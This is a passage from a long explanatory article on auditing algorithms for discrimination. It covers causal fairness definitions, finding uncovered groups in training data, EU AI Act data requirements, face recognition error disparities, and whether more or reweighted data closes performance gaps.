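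The New York police data have the same flaw, since officers found weapons only on people they frisked. Jung and colleagues therefore tested how their results would change if officers had relied on something missing from the records, such as suspicious answers. The disparity would have remained for both groups even if a hidden factor had tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon.

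The economists David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull used a different approach for bail decisions in New York City. A defendant's judge depends largely on who is on duty, so each judge sees a similar mix of people. Some judges release many more of them than others. Suppose that, for one racial group, the records show this:

| Share of defendants the judge releases | Share of those released who commit misconduct |
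|---|---|
| 70% | 12% |
| 80% | 14% |
| 90% | 16% |

If the pattern extends to a judge who released everyone, the misconduct rate for the whole group would be 18 per cent. The strictest judge released 70 of every 100 defendants, and 88 per cent of those, or 61.6, committed no misconduct. By that estimate, 82 of the 100 would have committed no misconduct if released, so this judge released about 75 per cent of them. A similar calculation gives a release rate of about 47 per cent for the other 18. The auditor can then repeat the calculation for another racial group and compare release rates for defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

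Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used this approach and attributed about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to disparate impact, and the rest to differences in risk. They also found that an algorithm trained without data on race recommended release for white defendants about 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

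The last step from 90 to 100 per cent is an extrapolation, and the method needs many decision makers who differ in leniency and receive cases almost at random. A single scoring model that handles every application provides no such variation. A lender could create it by approving a small random sample of the people its model rejects, though some of those loans would not be repaid.

### Fair rules with worse results

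Suppose an auditor has solved all these problems and a college wants an admissions rule that meets a causal definition of fairness. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) proved in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* that there is almost always an available alternative that every decision maker in a certain set would prefer to such a rule. These decision makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank applicants of the same race, and disagree only about how much weight to give diversity.

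Counterfactual equalised odds, one of the definitions, requires equal admission rates across races among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not. A sensible college would admit the strongest applicants of each race, down to a cut-off for that race. The limit on places and the first requirement together fix the cut-offs, so the second requirement can hold only by coincidence. Otherwise, to satisfy both, the college has to turn away some stronger applicants in favour of weaker ones of the same race. The proof assumes that applicants are spread smoothly, without large clusters of people whom the college values equally.

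In a simulated pool of 100,000 applicants, the alternatives to the fair rule produced more graduates and admitted more students from the disadvantaged group. But the theorem does not show that every group, or every applicant, does worse under the fair rule.

In the simulation, where the college knew only each applicant's race and test score, counterfactual fairness forced it to admit people by lottery. Suppose the applicant most likely to be admitted has a 40 per cent chance. The definition requires the same average chance if that person had belonged to the other race. The person might then have had any test score, so the average is over everyone of the other race. Nobody's chance is above 40 per cent, so everyone in that group must have a chance of exactly 40 per cent. By the same reasoning in reverse, everyone in the first group has a 40 per cent chance too.

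The lottery result doesn't hold if a change of race would move every applicant's score by the same number of points, because the college could then use two cut-offs that far apart. The result also doesn't apply to definitions that compare averages over broader groups, including Zhang and Bareinboim's, although rules based on those definitions are still usually worse than an alternative.

These theorems are a good reason not to write a causal definition of fairness into an admissions rule, but they are a weaker objection to auditing, because an auditor can measure an effect without requiring it to be zero. Nilforoshan and colleagues themselves recommend causal analysis for predicting the consequences of a rule, and they prove a similar result for the non-causal version of equalised odds. Their preferred alternatives may also set different cut-offs by race, which American colleges can hardly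 do since the Supreme Court ended affirmative action in admissions in 2023.

### Who draws the graph?

Making a company publish its causal graph in advance, as Kareem and Çeliktaş propose, would stop it from changing the graph after a complaint. The company would also keep a signed record of each decision, containing a digital fingerprint of the graph, and link the records so that later tampering would show. But it could still leave out an incriminating arrow from the start, as the researchers did in one test. Adding an unnecessary arrow did little harm, moving the share of changed decisions from 43.0 to 44.5 per cent, so a regulator should require companies to include any doubtful arrow.

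A regulator with the loan records could have caught the deletion. If gender affected approval only through debts and credit scores, the lender would approve men and women with the same debts and scores at the same rate, but in the synthetic data those rates differed.

Other choices are harder to check, such as whether region is a cause or a result of religion in the hiring example. Even experts may not agree. When Kareem and Çeliktaş asked two experts to draw the graph separately, their agreement was 0.81 on which arrows exist and 0.74 on which are acceptable, where 1 is perfect agreement.

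Advance publication therefore works best if someone other than the company approves the graph. Chockler and Halpern propose a scheme for banks in which a regulator would approve some inputs and learn where the bank got each one, such as from an application form or social media. The regulator would then check whether the remaining inputs reveal anything about protected attributes that the approved ones don't. This check works only for combinations of inputs that enough applicants share. Chockler and Halpern also expect that some of the regulator's choices could face legal challenges.

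### What an auditor should report

An audit report should include the graph, the reasons for any arrow the auditor left out, and the exact comparison behind each number, such as "the same CV under two names". It should also list the assumptions that the data cannot test, such as that the graph puts events in the right order, that no unrecorded common cause exists, or that a trend extends to a judge who releases everyone. The choice of which routes count as fair belongs on a separate list, because it is a moral or legal judgement.

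A sensitivity analysis then shows how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. In simple cases, the error from a hidden factor is:

error = points the factor adds to the selection rate × difference in how common it is between the groups

The first version of the hiring example showed a direct effect of 10 points. Growing up in the north raised an applicant's chance of selection by 20 points, and 75 per cent of group A grew up there, compared with 25 per cent of group B. Ignoring that 50-point gap produced an error of 20 × 0.5 = 10 points, which is the entire effect. A factor that added 10 points and was 20 percentage points more common in group A would have accounted for only 2 points.

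An auditor can judge whether a strong hidden factor is plausible by removing known variables and checking how much the estimate changes. Jung and colleagues deleted 20 recorded details about the circumstances of each stop from their simulated data, and their estimates of the disparity changed little. If removing a single ordinary variable, such as region, would produce a 10-point effect where none exists, an auditor who finds a 10-point effect should not tell a court that the tool responds to religion.

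## How can an auditor find groups that are missing from the training data?

Records can leave out people as well as variables. Suppose a health service trains a model to decide which patients should get a home visit. The training data might include only a handful of elderly women from villages. Villagers as a whole might number in the thousands but still make up a far smaller share of the data than of all patients. The data might also have no column for language, so nobody can tell how many patients needed an interpreter.

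A dataset can have any one of these problems without the others, and each takes different evidence to detect. An auditor can find the shortage of elderly village women by counting records. To learn whether villagers are under-represented, the auditor also needs figures on the patients the service treats. The auditor can't identify the patients who needed an interpreter until someone adds that information to the data. Finding a gap is only a reason to test the model, which may still work well for the people concerned.

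### Counting every combination

*Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) calls the description of a group a pattern. A pattern fixes the values of some attributes and leaves the others open, so "women" and "rural women aged 65 and over" are both patterns. The coverage of a pattern is the number of records that match it, and a pattern is covered if that number reaches a minimum that the auditor has chosen.

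Suppose the health service has 1,000 records:

| | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| Women under 65 | 300 | 100 |
| Women 65 and over | 40 | 8 |
| Men under 65 | 350 | 120 |
| Men 65 and over | 50 | 32 |

With a minimum of 30 records per group, the only uncovered pattern is rural women aged 65 and over, with eight records. An auditor who checked one attribute at a time would miss it, because the data include 448 women, 130 people aged 65 and over, and 260 rural people. Checking pairs of attributes would miss it too, because there are 48 women aged 65 and over, 108 rural women, and 40 rural people aged 65 and over.

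Raising the minimum to 50 leaves five patterns uncovered:

- women aged 65 and over (48)
- rural people aged 65 and over (40)
- urban women aged 65 and over (40)
- rural men aged 65 and over (32)
- rural women aged 65 and over (8)

The last three entries add little, since each describes part of a group higher up the list. Asudeh and colleagues therefore report only maximal uncovered patterns. An uncovered pattern is maximal if removing any one of its fixed attributes produces a covered pattern. "Women aged 65 and over" is maximal because both "women" and "people aged 65 and over" have more than 50 records. "Rural people aged 65 and over" is maximal for the same reason, so the auditor's list shrinks from five entries to two.

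### Searching the pattern tree

If each attribute has two values, a pattern can specify the first value, specify the second, or leave the attribute open, so d attributes give 3^d patterns. Three attributes give 27 patterns, ten give 59,049 and twenty give about 3.5 billion, so counting them all soon becomes impractical.

The patterns form a hierarchy. The top pattern leaves every attribute open and matches all 1,000 records, and each step down fixes one more attribute. A search could reach "women aged 65 and over" by fixing sex and then age, or age and then sex. To avoid this duplication, the researchers put the attributes in order and let each step fix only an attribute that comes later than those already fixed. Each pattern then has only one route from the top, which turns the hierarchy into a tree.

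Adding a condition to a description can never increase the number of matching records. Everything narrower than an uncovered pattern must therefore be uncovered, and everything broader than a covered pattern must be covered. Asudeh and colleagues use this to skip parts of the tree in three ways:

- **Pattern-Breaker** works from the top down and abandons a branch once it reaches an uncovered pattern. With a minimum of 50, it finds the two maximal patterns and never has to count the three narrower groups inside them.
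- **Pattern-Combiner** works from the bottom up and adds counts together. For example, 8 rural women and 32 rural men aged 65 and over make 40 rural people of that age. With a minimum of 30, only one of the eight fullest descriptions is uncovered, and every broader group that contains it also contains a covered one. The search can stop after eight counts, whereas Pattern-Breaker would need all 27.
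- **DeepDiver** follows one branch down to an uncovered pattern, then climbs until everything directly above is covered. With a minimum of 50, it might go from women to rural women to rural women aged 65 and over, then climb to women aged 65 and over. After that it can ignore everything above and below the maximal pattern it has found.

In tests on a million Airbnb listings, DeepDiver was generally as fast as the other two or faster. It took about 10 seconds to find every gap that involved one or two of 35 attributes. No method can be fast in every case, because the number of maximal uncovered patterns can grow exponentially. A sample of 1,000 listings with 13 attributes had several thousand of these patterns when a group needed at least 50 listings to count as covered. Most combined five or six attributes, while fewer than 40 combined two and only one involved a single attribute. An auditor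 with limited time should start with the broadest patterns, which involve the fewest attributes.

### Deciding which gaps matter

An auditor who checks each attribute separately can miss small groups defined by combinations of attributes. Asudeh and colleagues examined sex, age, race and marital status in Broward County's COMPAS records for 6,889 people, setting a minimum of 10 people per group. Every value of each attribute met the minimum, but the combinations contained 65 maximal uncovered patterns, which are groups that fall below the minimum but would meet it if any one of their defining attributes were dropped. Nineteen of these involved only two attributes. One was widowed Hispanics, with only two people in the data. Both had reoffended more than once, but two people are too few to support a prediction about a third.

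Someone who knows the field has to review such a list and remove combinations that are impossible or too rare to matter. That person can mistakenly remove a real group from the audit. The researchers give a pregnant man as an example of an impossible combination, but some transgender men become pregnant. In the COMPAS test, they also ruled out anyone under 20 who was not single, although some teenagers marry.

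The minimum number of records per group is also a matter of judgement. Asudeh and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of about 30, and a survey handbook that recommends 20 to 50 for each minor subgroup. Those numbers are far too low for some audits, because detecting a gap of 10 percentage points in selection rates can take about 390 people per group. A group can therefore meet the minimum in a test dataset and still be too small for an auditor to detect such a gap.

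Broad categories can hide more gaps. The 130 people aged 65 and over might all be under 75. A model may also learn less from 30 records collected at one clinic than from 30 collected at different clinics. Before relying on the counts, an auditor should split the age bands into narrower ones and check where the records came from.

### Choosing a population to compare with

Most developers work with what Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Bias in Data*, call "found data", which someone else collected, often for another purpose. To check whether such data under-represent a group, an auditor can calculate:

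representation ratio = group's share of the dataset ÷ group's share of the reference population

Rural people aged 65 and over make up 40 of the 1,000 records, or 4 per cent. If the census shows that they are also 4 per cent of the national population, the ratio is 1. But suppose the model will be used in a region where they are 12 per cent of patients. The ratio is then 0.33. Chance is an unlikely explanation for so large a shortfall:

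z = (0.04 − 0.12) ÷ √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 1,000) ≈ −7.8

More data would not necessarily help. A dataset 100 times as large with the same proportions would include 4,000 rural people aged 65 and over, enough to meet almost any minimum count, but their share would still be a third of what it should be.

A ratio of 1 can also be misleading. Shahbazi and colleagues give the example of a medical dataset for adults aged 18 to 60, of whom perhaps 5 per cent are pregnant. A random sample of 400 people would include about 20 who are pregnant, too few to learn much from, so a careful developer might deliberately recruit 100. The representation ratio for pregnant people would then be well above 1, and an auditor who treated every departure from 1 as a fault would wrongly criticise the developer.

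The reference population should be the people the system will make decisions about. For a benefit open to every resident, that may be the whole census population. For a hiring tool, it is closer to the people in the area who could do the job. Companies often find it easiest to use their current applicants or customers, but this leaves out people deterred by past treatment. Shahbazi and colleagues describe a survey of teenage drug use that reaches only high school students. The sample could match school enrolment figures perfectly and still omit dropouts and teenagers taught at home.

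It therefore helps to calculate the ratio both for the people who use a service and for those entitled to use it. If a group's ratio is 1 among users but 0.4 among those entitled, many of its members probably drop out before anyone creates a record of them. The census undercounts minorities, so a ratio based on it can understate their shortfall.

### Labelling photographs

Photo collections usually come without any record of who is in them. An auditor could pay online workers to label every face, but the cost rises with the number of pictures. *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets* (Mousavi, Shahbazi and Asudeh, 2023) presents a cheaper way to question the workers.

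Confirming that a group has too few examples is much harder than confirming that it has enough, because the unlabelled examples might still include more of its members. For example, an auditor might require at least 50 photographs of each group in a set of 1,000. If most of the photographs show men, workers will find 50 men quickly. If only three show women, workers would have to label more than 950 photographs to confirm that there are fewer than 50 women.

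Mousavi and colleagues instead show workers a set of pictures and ask whether it contains at least one woman. A "no" eliminates the whole set. After a "yes", the researchers split the set in half and ask again. Laboratories pool blood samples in a similar way to save money on tests.

Suppose the three women are in different sets of 50. Twenty questions cover all 1,000 photographs and eliminate 17 sets. Splitting each of the other three sets twice takes at most 12 more questions and leaves no more than 39 photographs that could show a woman. After at most 32 questions, the auditor knows that the dataset contains fewer than 50 women.

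Software could label the photographs for less, but it may have the same blind spots as the data it is supposed to check. Mousavi and colleagues tried DeepFace, a well-known face recognition package. On one dataset, only 8 per cent of the pictures it labelled as female showed women. An auditor who trusted those labels could have concluded that the dataset had enough women.

Workers make mistakes too, so the researchers gave the same question to several people and took the majority answer. A majority vote can correct carelessness but not a shared prejudice about what members of an ethnic group look like. Workers also cannot see a person's religion or most disabilities, and an auditor can ask them only about groups that someone has already thought of.

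### Clustering the results

Clustering lets an auditor search for a disadvantaged group without naming it first. A clustering program sorts people with similar records into groups, and the auditor checks whether the system treats any of them unusually badly. In the home-visit example, the model's errors might be concentrated among patients with short notes and many missed appointments. Staff might recognise these patients as the people who needed an interpreter.

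*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a known case of discrimination. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency DUO scored students on the risk that they were receiving grants improperly, using only their type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. Younger students, those in vocational education and those who lived near their parents got higher scores. As a result, students with a non-European migration background were more likely to be labelled high risk. The practice affected more than 350,000 students. The government apologised in 2024 and set aside €61 million for compensation.

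The researchers used data on 298,882 students from 2014 and 2019. Their tool works like this:

1. Put all the students in one cluster.
2. Find the cluster whose members' results vary most, here in whether DUO labelled them high risk.
3. Split that cluster into two groups of students with similar characteristics.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Using records set aside at the start, test whether the most extreme cluster really differs from everyone else.

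The last step matters because an extreme cluster will turn up by chance in almost any data. Holstege and colleagues therefore tested the clusters on separate records and corrected for the number tested.

The worst-treated cluster contained more vocational students, more students who lived near their parents, and more students aged 15 to 18 or 25 to 50. Aggregated figures from the national statistics office indicated that this profile matched that of students with a non-European migration background.

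That is encouraging, but the cluster closely matches DUO's own rule. Clustering showed which characteristics went with a high-risk label, but the connection with migration came from the outside statistics. Several of the researchers also belong to Algorithm Audit, which audited DUO in 2023, so the team knew which group had been disadvantaged. An auditor without that knowledge might have seen only a cluster of vocational students. The researchers regard the tool as a starting point for experts' judgement.

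The DUO case also offers little evidence about gaps in training data, because DUO's rule was not a trained model. With a trained model, a cluster of errors could come from missing examples, inaccurate records or a task that is harder for some people. The auditor has to return to the training data to find out which. If a group is also missing from the test data, no cluster will appear for it.

### Asking the people affected

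Consulting people outside the company helps an auditor because they often know which distinctions matter. Patients who needed an interpreter could probably explain why they missed appointments, for example if the service sent its letters in only one language. A disability organisation might point out that one column for "disabled" combines wheelchair users with deaf people, who face different obstacles in a video interview. A refugee charity might know that many of its clients have no postcode history.

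An auditor should ideally ask which groups the data could miss before the developer decides which attributes to record. Once a model is in use, collecting a missing attribute may mean contacting thousands of people again. The auditor should also speak to people who avoided the service or dropped out, since they won't be on the company's list of users.

Consultation can also produce a biased sample, because organised groups are easier to find than isolated people. Some people also have good reasons not to want to be counted. A column for immigration status could help an auditor detect discrimination, but it could also help the authorities find undocumented migrants. In such cases, a small, voluntary survey kept separate from the main records may be safer than a new column.

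### What the dataset alone cannot reveal

Clinics in two towns could hold identical sets of 1,000 records, with no column for housing, even though one clinic saw a fair cross-section of residents and the other turned away everyone without a permanent address. Any test that uses only the records will give the same result for both. To tell them apart, an auditor needs outside information, such as a census, a shelter's records or the clinic's admission rules.

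The same argument applies to the accuracy of the records. If doctors in one town overlooked a disease in women, the data would look just like data from a town where fewer women had it. An auditor doing a coverage count would find plenty of women in both towns' data and miss the error.

### Gaps in the text that trains language models

Developers train large language models on very large collections of text, most of it from the internet. These collections have no row for each person and rarely record who wrote a document. Auditors can count languages fairly easily and can sometimes guess the country from a web address, but they can seldom find out the writer's age, ethnicity or income.

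Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) warn in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models in policymaking* that the training data behind many commercial models come mainly from a few languages and countries. They argue that what is missing from the training text will be largely missing from what the model writes. They give no measurements, and most leading companies do not publish any.

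Some developers of open models have disclosed more. Meta reported in 2023 that 89.7 per cent of the training data for its Llama 2 model was in English and 0.17 per cent was in German, the next most common language it identified. The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL released Apertus with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025. Its developers say that 40 per cent of its 15 trillion training tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, are non-English and cover more than 1,000 languages. An equal split among 1,000 languages would give each 0.04 per cent of the total, but small languages get much less because large ones take much more. The world has roughly 7,000 languages, so most are probably absent from the data.

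A count of text by language can hide regional gaps, because English text from Lagos and London goes into the same total. Pooled hiring results can hide a disparity in one job in the same way. Opinions are harder to count, because the amount of text expressing a view is a poor measure of how many people hold it. One person may post a thousand comments while many others post none. Older people, people who cannot read and people without internet access may have left hardly any text, and the labels in the collection will not show that gap.

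When the training data are secret, an auditor can look for indirect evidence, for example in the tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens. A common type of tokeniser builds its vocabulary by repeatedly joining the pair of neighbouring fragments that occurs most often, so the order of the joins is a rough record of how frequent the pairs were. Jonathan Hayase and colleagues showed in 2024 that comparing this order with samples of known languages can reveal the mix of text a tokeniser was trained on. They estimated that 39 per cent of the text used to train the tokeniser for OpenAI's GPT-4o was not in English. A company can train the tokeniser and the model on different mixtures, so this is only a clue to the model's training data.

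A model's answers can also suggest which groups are missing from its training data. In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues put questions from American opinion polls to several language models and compared the answers with those of different groups. The models poorly reflected the views of widowed people and people aged 65 and over. The training data may contain too little text by those groups, but companies also train models on human ratings of their answers, which can shift the opinions the models express.

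Poor performance is ambiguous evidence of missing data, for similar reasons. Amazon's shopping assistant failed on most questions without a verb, and a lack of training text in dialects that allow such questions is one of several possible causes. Fluent answers do not rule out a gap, since training on a related language with much more text can improve a model's answers. Without access to the data, an auditor can usually report that a model performs badly for a group, but can only suggest that missing text is the reason.

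### What Article 10 of the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act legally requires some of these checks from providers of high-risk systems, although the requirements for hiring and credit tools start only in December 2027. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, training, validation and testing data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used. A provider can meet these standards by combining several datasets.

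The data must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used, as far as its purpose requires. This is a reason to compare the data with the population served rather than with a national average. A provider that sold the home-visit model to a mostly rural region could not safely rely on its data matching the country as a whole.

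Article 10 also requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. Providers must identify data gaps that prevent compliance with the Act and work out how to address them. But the article sets no minimum count or ratio, so a provider initially decides for itself whether eight rural women aged 65 and over are "sufficiently representative". If it decides they are, it has no gap to report. If a system does not involve training a model, these requirements apply only to its testing data.

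Checking for bias often requires data that privacy law restricts. The EU's data protection rules give special protection to information on matters such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, though not to age or sex. Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The regulation gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits.

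The use must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits re-use and applies up-to-date security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict controls and a duty of confidentiality.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
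- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

According to National Law Review, European data protection authorities asked in January 2026 for the permission to stay strictly necessary and clearly limited. The final text keeps the "strictly necessary" test for everyone it covers. The first condition could matter a lot in practice, because an organisation will find it hard to justify collecting each person's ethnicity if aggregated statistics like those in the DUO audit can answer the question.

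Article 4a allows but does not require the newly included organisations to look for bias. It gives no permission to outside testers who neither provide nor use the system, such as researchers or journalists, and the ban on sharing prevents a company that relies on Article 4a from giving them the sensitive data it has collected.

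## Do gaps in the data cause the unequal results, and does filling them help?

A group can be scarce in a model's training data and also get worse results without the first causing the second. The audit that did most to make people suspect a causal link tested software that labels faces as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, submitted photographs of 1,270 members of parliament to products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They chose three African and three Nordic countries whose parliaments had many women, so that the photographs would show both sexes and a wide range of skin colour. These were the error rates:

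| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Older test collections could easily hide such a problem because they included few darker-skinned women. These women made up 21.3 per cent of the new collection, but only 4.4 per cent of IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 7.4 per cent of Adience, another benchmark. IBM's product got 12.1 per cent of the new photographs wrong. With the same error rate for each group but IJB-A's mix of people, it would have got about 5 per cent wrong.

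To check whether poor photographs explained the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where picture quality was consistent. Microsoft's product mislabelled 23.8 per cent of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. None of the companies disclosed its training data, so the audit established the disparity but could only suggest a cause.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test about a year later. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points at the three companies. At Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, the rate was 31.4 and 22.5 per cent respectively. A commentary in *Communications of the ACM* points out that this does not prove the first audit caused the improvement. Microsoft said it had changed both its training data and its testing, so outsiders could not tell how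 much the new data had contributed.

### Face recognition in current government tests

Government laboratories still find large differences in error rates between groups when software identifies people, which is a different task from labelling a face as male or female. In a one-to-many search, software compares a photograph with a whole database, and a false positive is a match returned for someone who is not in it. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a false positive rate for women born in East Asia about 200 times that for women born in Eastern Europe. For women born in West Africa, one rate was about 19 times as high. Elsewhere in the same results, the ratio was no more than 3.

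The size of each group in the database affects these ratios, because a larger group offers more chances of a false match. NIST's database held 94,115 women from East Asia, 27,994 from Eastern Europe and 10,675 from West Africa. If false matches occurred only within a group and rose in proportion to its size, correcting for size would cut the East Asian ratio from 200 to about 60 and raise the West African ratio from 19 to about 50.

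Training data may explain some of the remaining differences between groups. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, poor photography often causes false negatives, which are failures to match two pictures of the same person. False positives differ between groups even when the pictures are good, and too few training examples from a group can be the reason. In 2019 NIST found that some algorithms developed in China reversed the usual pattern and had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. Their developers probably trained them on more East Asian faces, but NIST did not examine the training data. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that differences between groups persist in the latest tests of one-to-one matching, which compares a face with a single photograph.

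In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluated the software that police use to search the Police National Database. At one setting, the false positive rate was 0.04 per cent for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. It was 9.9 per cent for Black women, although only 60 of the 401 volunteers were Black women. The laboratory's own test database held about 30,000 photographs of each sex in each of the three ethnic groups, so an imbalance there could not explain the differences.

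A stricter setting eliminated the false positives without retraining. But the software then found the right person in 91.9 per cent of searches instead of nearly all of them, and in only 87 per cent when that person was Black. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully lobbied to keep using a system they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

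Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the software dates from 2020 and that its maker has updated it several times since. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) found that, at some settings, the software's intended replacement is highly accurate and shows no significant difference between groups.

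### Noise, bias and variance

An auditor who can retrain a model can find out more about the cause of a gap. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error into three parts. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a new sample of the same size:

- **Noise** is the error that even the best possible prediction from the recorded information would make. Two patients with identical records can have different outcomes.
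- **Bias**, in the statistical sense, is the error that comes from a typical model differing from that best prediction, for example because the model is too simple.
- **Variance** is the error that comes from the accidents of a particular sample. With few examples, a couple of unusual patients can change what the model learns.

The gap between groups 0 and 1 is then:

gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

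N, B and V stand for each group's average noise, bias and variance. Suppose a health service's home-visit model makes these errors:

| | Urban patients | Rural patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 8% | 9% | 1 point |
| Bias | 2% | 4% | 2 points |
| Variance | 2% | 7% | 5 points |
| Total error | 12% | 20% | 8 points |

More records of the same kind from rural patients would reduce only the variance. They would not reduce the noise, because the service would still be missing whatever distinguishes patients with identical records. The service would have to record something new, such as how far each patient lives from a clinic, to reduce the noise. It would need a more flexible model to reduce the bias.

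### How much more data?

Chen and colleagues model each group's error as a learning curve:

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of training records from the group, β sets how quickly the error falls, and α sets how large the part that falls is. The last term, δ, is the error that remains however many records the developer collects. In the home-visit example, δ is the noise plus the bias, or 13 per cent for rural patients. Suppose α is 1.4 and β is 0.5 for both groups, and the data include 4,900 urban patients. If the service adds only rural records, the curve gives:

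| Rural records | Rural error | Gap with urban patients |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20% | 8 points |
| 1,600 | 16.5% | 4.5 points |
| 4,900 | 15% | 3 points |
| Unlimited | 13% | 1 point |

The first 1,200 extra records close 3.5 points of the gap, and the next 3,300 close only 1.5. A developer can estimate this kind of curve before paying for new data by training on random portions of the existing records and extrapolating. The extrapolation gets less reliable the further it goes, and δ is especially hard to estimate.

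The curve also leaves out that a model can learn about rural patients from urban ones. When Chen and colleagues trained a separate model for each group, errors went up for both groups. In 2021 Esther Rolf and colleagues proposed adding a term to the formula for the size of the whole dataset.

Chen and colleagues tried their method on American census records, predicting whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed high earners more often among women than among men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut this gap in false negative rates by 40 per cent. They estimated that even with unlimited data, a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain, along with a gap of about 8 points in false positive rates.

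Some of the remaining gap came from managers and executives. Among the high earners in those jobs, the model missed 41 per cent of the women and 16 per cent of the men. The researchers suggest that the recorded variables explain male managers' pay better than female managers' pay, in which case more detailed job categories would help more than more rows of data.

A small group does not always get the worst predictions, so an auditor who assumes it does may check the wrong group. In a test on the notes of 25,879 intensive care patients, 71 per cent of whom were white, the model that predicted deaths was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4 per cent.

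### Experiments that change the mix

The most direct way to test whether a group's share of the data matters is to change that share and retrain the model. In 2020 Agostina Larrazabal and colleagues used two large public collections of chest X-rays to train models to recognise diseases, with women making up 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the patients in the training set. The models generally performed worse on the sex that was scarcer in training. Even with a 75 to 25 split, average performance on the smaller group was significantly worse than with an equal split. Because the researchers controlled the mix, their results are much stronger evidence that the data caused the difference than a comparison of products whose training data nobody outside the company has seen.

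Nina Weng and colleagues re-examined the same two collections in 2023 and found that imbalance explained only part of the unequal results. Some gaps between men and women remained after they balanced the training data, and which sex got the better results depended on the collection and the disease. They suspected that breast tissue might obscure the lungs, but cropping it out did not remove the gaps. They concluded that features of the datasets mattered more than physical differences between the sexes. Those features could include how hospitals chose and labelled the images.

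Changing the mix of groups in the data can affect bias as well as variance. A single simple model trained on two groups with different patterns of disease will fit the larger group better. Raising the smaller group's share of the data moves the model towards that group's pattern and reduces the model's bias for that group, but may make it fit the larger group less well.

### When the model predicts the wrong thing

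A model can also disadvantage a group that is well represented in the data. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Their data included more than 6,000 Black patients. The algorithm predicted how much a patient would cost rather than how ill the patient was. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with similar illnesses, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, they had about 26 per cent more chronic conditions than white patients.

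Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) recount in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of those selected for extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The 46.5 per cent comes from a simulation that swapped healthier white patients for sicker Black ones. Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new models on the same patients, without adding any. Black patients made up about 14 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and about 27 per cent when it predicted chronic conditions.

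The algorithm predicted cost and was checked against cost records, and it did about equally well for both groups, so neither a coverage count nor the split into noise, bias and variance would have exposed the problem. Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude historical bias in the recorded outcomes from their method. More records of the same kind would only have helped the algorithm predict the unequal spending more precisely. An auditor should ask what the model predicts, and who chose that target, before recommending more data.

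### Collecting, reweighting and inventing data

Targeted collection works best when variance causes the gap. In a test on book reviews, Chen and colleagues' model predicted ratings less accurately for books by women, the smaller group. The team's estimates suggested that more reviews of women's books could close the gap completely. But added records can also introduce errors. If a developer gets all its extra X-rays of women from one hospital, the model may learn to recognise that hospital's scanner instead of the disease.

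**Reweighting** costs less because it uses only existing records. With 900 urban patients and 100 rural ones, a developer can count each rural patient nine times as heavily during training, so that the two groups have equal influence. This can help when a simple model fits the majority at the minority's expense. But the model still sees only 100 rural patients, and any odd cases among them now matter nine times as much. Statisticians estimate the loss of precision with the effective sample size:

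effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

Here the effective sample size is 1,800² ÷ 9,000 = 360. For estimating an average, the 1,000 weighted records are about as informative as 360 equally weighted ones.

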